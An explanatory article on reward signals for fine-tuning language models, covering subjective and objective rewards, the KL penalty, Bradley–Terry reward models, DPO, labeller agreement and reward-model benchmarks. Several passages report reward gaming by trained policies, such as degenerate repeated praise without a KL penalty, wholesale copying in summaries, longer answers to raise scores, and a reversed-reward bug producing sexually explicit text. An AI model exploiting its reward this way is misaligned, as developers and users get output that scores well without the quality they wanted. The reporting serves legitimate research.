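# Subjective and Objective Reward Signals in Fine-Tuning Language Models

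## What a reward is and what makes it subjective or objective

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it, or train it further so that people can use it. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods of fine-tuning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The reward can represent a judgement on which reasonable people differ, such as how helpful a piece of advice is, or a fact that anyone can check, such as whether a sum is correct.

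### From predicting text to learning from scores

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert (2026) shows the difference in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note on the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

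The simplest way to fine-tune a pretrained model is to train it to imitate good answers. People or stronger models write the answers, and training raises the probability of each token in them, using the same calculation as in pretraining. This is usually called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. Its weakness is that it treats the written answer as the only right one. Padula and Soemers (2024) illustrate this with addition in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*. To work out 6 + 10 + 7 + 1 + 3, a model can start with any pair of terms. If the written answer starts by adding 10 and 7, imitation training pushes the model away from starting with 6 and 10, even though that step is also correct. A reward based on the value of the expression is the same whichever pair the model adds first.

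Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. Each round begins with a training prompt. The model samples an answer one token at a time according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The scoring procedure gives the finished answer a single number. An update rule then adjusts the model's parameters, the numeric settings inside the network, to make the tokens of a well-scored answer more probable and those of a poorly scored one less probable. Most update rules use the *advantage*, which is how much better an answer scored than expected, rather than the raw score. Researchers call the model in this role the *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to answers.

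In a small experiment reported in *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts. Each round used one answer to each of 1,024 prompts, and 60 rounds took about three hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The policy learns from answers it has produced itself, so it can also learn from its bad ones, which imitation does not allow. But if it never produces a good answer, no score can guide it towards one, so developers normally train it by imitation first.

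### The quantity that training maximises

The standard goal of this kind of training, which Yin and colleagues set out in fuller notation, is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$$

Here $J$ is the policy's overall result, $x$ is a prompt from the training collection, and $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy. The policy's parameters, $\theta$, are the only thing that training can change. The probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number assigned to that answer. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the variables in its subscript. The first average is over prompts and the policy's answers to them, so the first term is the policy's expected reward. The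 second is over prompts alone.

The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that training started from. A frozen copy of that model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

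It is zero when the two policies agree on every answer, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how much this difference counts against the reward.

A toy case shows the trade-off between getting more reward and staying close to the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy scores 0.5, all of it from reward. A policy that always gives the first answer gets the full reward of 1 but loses 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35, to the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so it scores 0.65. The best policy gives the first answer a probability of about 88 per cent and scores 0.72. It keeps some of the reference policy's variety, whereas maximizing reward alone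 would remove all of it.

Developers penalise distance from the starting model because a reward is only a stand-in for the quality they want. A policy that drifts far from ordinary text may produce strings that a trained scoring model rates far too high because its training data contained nothing like them. Padula and Soemers give this as the reason for measuring distance from the starting model rather than from the previous round's model. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for training that keeps raising the reward after the quality behind it has stopped improving.

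Researchers have not settled on a value for $\beta$. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, set it to 0.5, while Yin and colleagues set it to 0 in their own runs, which removed the penalty. When Padula and Soemers dropped the penalty while training models to write positive film reviews, rewards rose faster and ended higher. They add that the reviews' grammar and style may have suffered, which a reward for positive sentiment would not have reflected.

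### What a score stands for and what computes it

The formula is the same wherever $r$ comes from. In *Coevolving with the Other You*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024) divide reward functions into subjective ones, which are models trained on human preference data, and objective ones, which are rules that experts set in advance. They tried one of each, a sentiment model for film reviews and a rule-based reward for school mathematics.

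These definitions classify a reward by how its score is produced. This works in the two cases at hand, where the trained model scored an opinion and the rule scored a fact, but elsewhere it confuses what the score represents with how it is computed. The words "subjective" and "objective" are more useful if they describe only what the score represents. A subjective reward then represents a judgement on which people can reasonably differ, and an objective reward represents a checkable fact. Either kind can be computed by a trained model, whose behaviour comes from data, or by a fixed program, whose every step someone wrote down.

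| | A trained model computes the score | A fixed program computes the score |
|---|---|---|
| **The score stands for an opinion** | A reward model that predicts people's preferences | The VADER word list for sentiment |
| **The score stands for a fact** | A model that compares an answer with a reference answer | An exact-match check, or a set of tests for a program |

A *reward model* is a language model that has learned, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict how much people would like an answer. It reads the prompt and the answer and returns a number. It suits open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, which have no single right answer to compare with. Yin and colleagues also apply one to mathematics problems, where it also scores answers without access to the solution.

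*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) shows that a fixed program can score an opinion. The program rates how positive or negative a short text is, using a word list and five rules. To make the list, Hutto and Gilbert gathered more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms, and had ten people rate each from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They removed entries whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely. About 7,500 remained, each with its average rating as its value, such as 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible". The rules then adjust these values in context. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen the sentiment. Adverbs such as "extremely" or "marginally" strengthen or weaken it, and a negation shortly before a word reverses it. The word "but" halves the weight of what comes before it and raises the weight of what comes after by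 half.

The program uses only lookups and arithmetic, so the same text always gets the same score. But the score represents an averaged opinion. Hutto and Gilbert asked raters for the value that "most other people" would choose, because early trials had shown that this wording made ratings vary less. Individual raters still differed. When sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, they scored 0.84 for agreement with the group's judgment, where 1 is perfect, while the program scored 0.96.

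Turning the list into a reward takes one line. Marks and colleagues scored a text $s$ as

$$r(s)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{w\in s}V(w),\;-10,\;+10\Big)$$

where $V(w)$ is the listed value of the word $w$ and "clip" cuts off anything beyond ±10; without the limits, training collapsed. A review in which "good" and "great" are the only listed words earns (1.9 + 3.1)/5, or exactly 1. This version uses the list without the five rules, so a review that calls a film "not great" still collects the full credit for "great". A fixed program can be wrong about the opinion it stands for, and here anyone can read off how.

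A trained model can also score sentiment, so the source of the reward can change while its meaning stays the same. Padula and Soemers trained two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, to write positive completions of film reviews, once with rewards from DistilBERT, a trained sentiment model, and once with rewards from VADER, a programmed scorer. Both models improved steadily with either reward. A third, Llama Code 13B, improved with neither, which they tentatively attribute to a software incompatibility. The results show that replacing a learned score with a programmed one need not disrupt training, but the comparison rests on training curves and not on a reading of the reviews, so it cannot establish that the two rewards produced the same prose.

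Checking an answer against a fact sometimes requires a trained model. The reference may have 1/2 where the policy wrote 0.5, or the policy may have worded a phrase differently, and nobody can list every equivalent form in advance. For questions from many school and university subjects, Yin and colleagues therefore use a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare the final answer with the reference. It returns 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if there is no final answer to extract. Such a model makes mistakes, but whether the two answers agree is still a matter of fact.

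When answers follow a fixed format, as in multiple-choice questions, a program is enough to check them. *StructVRM* (2025) gives the rule in its simplest form: the reward is 1 if $\hat{y}=y$ and 0 otherwise, where $\hat{y}$ is the policy's answer and $y$ is the reference. Running code against a set of tests works on the same principle. A program or model that decides whether an answer is correct is called a *verifier*, and one verifier can combine the two. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a program checks each answer first and a trained model rechecks only those the program rejected.

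A reward can use objective measurements to stand in for a subjective quality. Padula and Soemers trained a model to write board games in a formal language. Their reward program compiled each game, played it 100 times with random moves, and measured how evenly wins were split between the players, how often play finished within 500 turns, and how seldom it ended in a draw. These measurements are facts about the game, but Padula and Soemers wanted good games, and whether a balanced, decisive game is a good one is a matter of taste.

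### Why the two common names leave two cases out

Practitioners mostly sort rewards under two abbreviations, RLHF and RLVR. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training against a reward model, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) means training against a verifier. Lambert says his team coined the term RLVR in 2024 in its work on Tülu 3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines RLVR by its "deterministic, programmatically checkable reward signals" and credits it with removing the subjectivity of RLHF. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) draws the same contrast between a learned model that judges taste and a program such as a unit test.

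These definitions of RLHF and RLVR each specify both what the reward judges and what computes it. In RLHF, a trained model scores a matter of opinion, and in RLVR, a fixed program checks a matter of fact. The pairings arose for practical reasons, because nobody can write down what makes advice helpful, so developers train a model to predict it, whereas comparing two whole numbers takes a line of code. But the definitions leave out the other two combinations. VADER is a deterministic program that scores a matter of opinion, and a trained model can check whether two answers match, which is a matter of fact.

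Researchers deal with this by broadening the terms in different ways. Marks and colleagues call their training on the VADER list RLHF, presumably because people supplied the ratings. Yin and colleagues use RLVR for training with their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier as well as for training with a rule. Their broader usage is more convenient because it classifies a reward by what the score represents, however the score is computed. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, sorts rewards in much the same way. It separates verifiable from non-verifiable tasks, but uses some model-assisted signals for the verifiable tasks and some hand-written constraints, alongside a learned preference model, for the non-verifiable ones.

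### How researchers measure the results

The same distinction applies to the benchmarks researchers use to test the effects of training. Some benchmarks check answers against a key or run them as code. Others use a *judge*, a language model that grades or compares answers. Eight benchmarks recur in the research on the two kinds of reward.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
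| GSM8K | School-level word problems in arithmetic | Final answers that match the key |
| MATH500 | 500 competition problems in mathematics | Final answers that match the key |
| AIME | Problems from a hard US high-school contest | Final answers that match the key |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions, from a description | Programs that pass their tests |
| MBPP | Basic Python exercises | Programs that pass their tests |
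| AlpacaEval 2 | Responses to general instructions | How often a judge prefers the response to a fixed model's, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | Responses to difficult requests from chatbot users | How often a judge prefers the response to a fixed model's |
| WildBench | Responses to requests from real chatbot conversations | A judge's grades or comparisons, with a checklist for each task |

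A checked score means the same thing in every laboratory, apart from differences in how the software extracts the answer, but it is noisy when the test is small. *AIME* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, explains that the contest has two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One lucky answer among the year's 30 questions raises the score by more than three percentage points. Vals AI therefore ran every model eight times on each year's questions and averaged the results.

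A judged score depends on which model does the judging. Yin and colleagues had two language models grade one of their models on AlpacaEval 2, and its score was 61.2 per cent under the first judge and 21.9 per cent under the second. The three models they compared kept the same order under both judges, with the same one clearly ahead. Rankings within a study are thus safer to rely on than percentages, which cannot be compared between studies that use different judges. Evaluation is also partly circular when a study trains a policy against a reward model and then has a judge grade it, because the reward and the grade are both a language model's estimate of quality and may both favour, for example, longer answers.

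The strongest models now score so near the top of several of these tests that the tests no longer separate them. Researchers call such benchmarks *saturated*. By April 2026 the best model scored 98.13 per cent on AIME, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MATH500 score, though it warns that developers may omit a result for reasons other than saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026).

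Small models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tests. Before any fine-tuning, the four-billion-parameter model in the study by Yin and colleagues scored 71.6 per cent on MATH500, 7.7 on AIME and 4.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Small models are also the ones most researchers can afford to train repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Each run in that study took between 20 and 27 processor-hours. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, took 147,000, though on different hardware.

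## Rewards learned from human judgements

A subjective reward has to start from human judgements, because only people can say which of two answers is kinder or more cheerful. A policy generates far more answers during training than anyone could read, so developers collect a limited number of judgements, fit a model to them, and use that model to score the rest.

### A sentiment classifier as the reward

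The simplest such model is a sentiment classifier. Developers train a small language model on reviews labelled positive or negative, so that it outputs the probability that a review is positive. They then freeze the classifier and use it to train the policy, which receives the opening of a film review and writes the rest. The classifier scores the result, and the reward is either the probability $p$ itself or the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two differ near the top of the scale, where going from 90 to 99 per cent adds 0.09 to the probability but 2.4 to the log odds, which have no upper limit.

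*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (2024) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice for this kind of training, to fine-tune GPT-2. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. On prompts held back from training, the average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Because training maximised this same score, the increase does not show how a reader would judge the reviews.

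*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) includes a study in which three people rated each of 100 film review completions per GPT-2 policy. A classifier supplied the policies' reward for this task. Higher ratings mean more positive or more coherent text.

| Source of the completions | Sentiment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 trained with PPO and a KL penalty | 3.58 | 3.46 |
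| GPT-2 trained with PPO and no penalty | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| The original human reviewers | 3.01 | 4.13 |

With the penalty, readers found the reviews about half a point more positive, and the small loss of coherence was within the noise. Without it, sentiment rose by well over a point, but coherence fell by nearly half a point. One completion from the policy trained without the penalty rates its film 4 out of 5, then 5 out of 5, and keeps repeating "I highly recommend these movies!" Padula and Soemers had suspected similar damage in their own runs without a penalty, but the reward was their only evidence.

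A classifier used as a reward also reflects the sense of "positive" in its training text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used it as the reward for a GPT-2 policy that continued passages from books. They trained another policy on people's choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation. Readers preferred the second policy's continuations for 77 per cent of the passages, presumably because happy events in a story do not read much like praise for a product.

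### From choices to a score

Asking people directly about the task avoids that mismatch, but the form of the question matters. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers, the people paid to judge the texts, for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from each other, and scores could bunch around values such as 7 and 8. Ratings also drifted over a training run as labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output. The team switched to asking labellers which of four continuations was best, and many later studies ask them to choose the better of two.

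A choice is not yet a number that training can maximise. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

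The left-hand side is the probability that a person shown prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the chance that a person prefers the first is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because the chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 95 per cent when the first answer scores 3 points higher.

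Fitting a reward model means working backwards from choices to scores. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. It scores both answers in every recorded comparison, and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

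Here $y_w$ is the answer that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not. A surprising choice also shifts the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the scores is proportional in size to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 27 per cent in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

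If many people judge the same pair of answers, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability for each answer equals the share of people who chose it. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is about 1. The reward model therefore records disagreement as a small gap, without the reason for it. The gap is zero both when everyone is indifferent between two bland answers and when readers with strong views are evenly split.

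### Early results with human comparisons

In an early application of this method to a pretrained language model, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Because labellers picked the best of four texts, the reward model used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with four terms in the denominator.

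Fine-tuning for style required few human comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons, readers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for sentiment and 86 per cent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons did not improve these results. The policy generated two million continuations during training, or 400 for each of the 5,000 comparisons.

The team trained the summarisation policy with 60,000 comparisons, collected during training so that labellers could judge its latest output. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the news articles. But the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news. On both tasks, labellers slightly preferred a baseline that took the first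 three sentences of the source.

Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each task and found that 26 on one task and 29 on the other made only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 on each task before training. The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and labellers could check a summary quickly by looking for copied sentences. The researchers concluded that the labellers had been assessing something other than the quality the team wanted. The reward model learned to match those assessments because the method trains it only on labellers' judgements.

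A bug demonstrated the same thing by accident. It reversed the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language, so training favoured fluent text that labellers would like least. Labellers on the sentiment task had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

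OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 and its customers' requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained the model to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then fitted a reward model to labellers' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and trained the policy against it on 31,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the new model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The team had hired 40 contractors as labellers, and the paper describes the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers, rather than with human values in general. In a preliminary test, labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the reward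 model had learned more than the individual tastes of the labellers who trained it.

### Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

These projects trained a reward model and then a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual goal, expected reward minus the KL penalty. The policy that achieves this has a known form:

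$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier toy case, with rewards of 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and $\beta=0.5$, the factors are $e^2$ (about 7.39) and 1. The first answer's probability is therefore 7.39/8.39, or 88 per cent, as given there.

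For real text, $Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy:

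$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)\big],\qquad s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores that the policy's own probabilities imply for the chosen and rejected answers. Minimising this loss makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. DPO learns from the same human choices, but it is not strictly reinforcement learning because training needs no new answers from the policy. This also means that the policy gets no feedback on answers outside the recorded pairs.

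In the best-known test of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to complete IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier instead of people to choose the better of two completions. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could plot its average score against the KL divergence from the starting model for 22 training runs. DPO scored highest at every level of divergence, ahead even of PPO with direct access to the classifier. The test therefore measured how efficiently each method optimises a known reward, and gives no evidence about whether people like the reviews. When people compared summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58 per cent of the time.

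### How often people agree

Any reward fitted to human choices reflects the disagreements among the people who made those choices. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and that a group held out from training agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports similar rates for summaries, with 72 per cent agreement among labellers and 73 per cent among the researchers. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

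Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness. When labellers for Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25 per cent, they agreed on 38 per cent of the sentiment questions and 46 per cent of the Reddit summaries. The researchers, who had designed the tasks and had reason to take care, agreed on 62 and 61 per cent. Better labellers would therefore help, but even the researchers disagreed on nearly four questions in ten. One summary may be accurate but clumsy and another fluent but incomplete, and people weigh such faults differently.

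Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed 87 per cent of the time when one set of summaries was clearly worse, and 65 per cent of the time when they compared the best output of DPO and PPO. Comparisons are therefore likely to become noisier as policies improve and their answers get closer in quality.

If two labellers agree 73 per cent of the time, a reward model that always picks the answer most people prefer would match a randomly chosen labeller between 73 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. The upper figure applies if every pair of answers divides people in the same proportion, which must be about 84 to 16 because 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. No reward model can do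 better when the test is a single person's choice. Collecting several opinions on each pair gives a less noisy target. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

### When only taste separates the answers

Ordinary comparisons between answers reflect both taste and fact. A labeller may reject an answer for its dull style or for a false date, and a reward model can score well by detecting such errors. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the factual part. Their WritingPreferenceBench, first released in 2025, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical faults or obvious departures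 from the request. Trained annotators then graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much.

The researchers tested four standard reward models, which output a score directly, and three that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

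| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasons first | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasons first | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons first | 81.8 | 73.3 |

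The standard models average 52.7 per cent over both languages. Ying and colleagues contrast this with 95 per cent on RewardBench, an older test in which many responses contain factual or safety errors, and infer that reward models mostly learn to detect mistakes. The three models that reason first average about 67 per cent in English and 62 in Chinese. This is clearly better than the standard models, but the lead is much smaller than the abstract's figure of 81.8 per cent suggests, because that is one model's English score. Reasoning also does not help reliably. General-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 per cent, and those built to reason did no better than the others.

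One row of the table is also probably a copying error, because AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are different models from different developers, yet their English results match to the decimal in seven of eight genres. This makes little difference to the main result. One English score counts for an eighth of the 52.7 per cent average, so an error of ten points would move the average by just over one point. The paper's text also differs from the table in places. For example, it gives 64.5 per cent as the best Chinese score of a model that reasons first.

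The results support the conclusion that a high score on a general benchmark is poor evidence of good taste in writing, but they do not show that reward models cannot judge writing. RM-Mistral scored 62.6 per cent on 1,200 English pairs, which is far above chance, and AceMath was built for mathematics, so its trouble with poetry is unsurprising. The texts also appear to be loosely matched for length, since the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

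### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers choose reward models largely by their benchmark scores, and much of what the benchmarks test is factual. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) based *RewardBench 2* on accuracy because preferences are subjective. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the subject, and ties. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one acceptable answer above three others, so guessing earns 25 per cent. The ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and shows little preference among the right answers. The best model in the paper scored 84.1 per cent overall, but only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter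 "u".

A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to each prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers.

The scores were less useful for predicting the results of training. The same team ran PPO with 17 reward models on one starting policy, Tülu 3 8B after imitation training. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These had been trained from a different model than the policy, for instance from Meta's own fine-tuned version of Llama when the policy was a Tülu model.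 The researchers advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Other groups have also found that reward model benchmark scores are weakly linked to the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the size of the reward model was a better predictor of policy quality than its benchmark score. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model led to higher Arena-Hard scores than training with a 7-billion-parameter one, where the policy increased its reward largely by writing longer answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking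 of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks adapted for the same purpose.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, offer one explanation, which is that a reward model can prefer the right reply for an unsound reason. They compared two reward models that reason before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. They then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They attribute this difference to the reward models' reasons. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40 per cent. In one example, a user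 is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points and leave out the sympathy.

When Lai and colleagues trained reward models to get both the verdict and the reason right, the policies trained with them improved too. One weakness of this evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether others matched them, so a reason counted as sound if it agreed with Gemini's. The team did check Gemini's decisions against human annotators.

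*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) argues that accuracy is the wrong measure of a reward model because it counts all errors equally. How training changes an answer's probability depends on the answer's advantage and its current probability. If the reward model misjudges an answer but still scores it below the policy's average, the policy will generally move away from it. A wrong score also has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer.

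Some errors in the reward help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and is common, and every other answer has a reward of −1. With the exact reward, the policy first moves toward the mediocre answer, where it can stall for a very long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt.

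They then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the policy improved. The correlation was weak and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to their theory usually made accuracy a better predictor, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. These experiments used another reward model as a substitute for the true reward, so the evaluation is partly circular, though a check with a GPT judge gave similar results. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores, which affects how fast a policy can learn from them.

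## Rewards from checking an answer

A reward model estimates how people would judge an answer. When a task has a right answer, a verifier can instead check the policy's output against something fixed, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or the expected contents of a database. The check often takes only a few lines of code, but deciding what counts as a match is hard, because a badly chosen rule can reject correct outputs or reward faulty ones.

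### Matching a mathematical answer

*Lecture 5*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, uses the example question "What is the sum of all primes < 20?" The reward is 1 if the policy's answer is 77. The policy also writes out its working, so the checking program must first find the answer in the output.

Developers usually tell the policy to put the final answer in a fixed place, such as after the words "The answer is", and the program extracts it from there. A cruder program takes the last number in the text, so it would extract 8 instead of 77 from "The sum is 77, from 8 primes". The program then normalises the answer by removing differences that do not matter, such as spaces, currency signs and the comma in 1,000. It compares the result with the reference character by character, as numbers, or with algebra software that recognises x(x + 1) and x² + x as equal.

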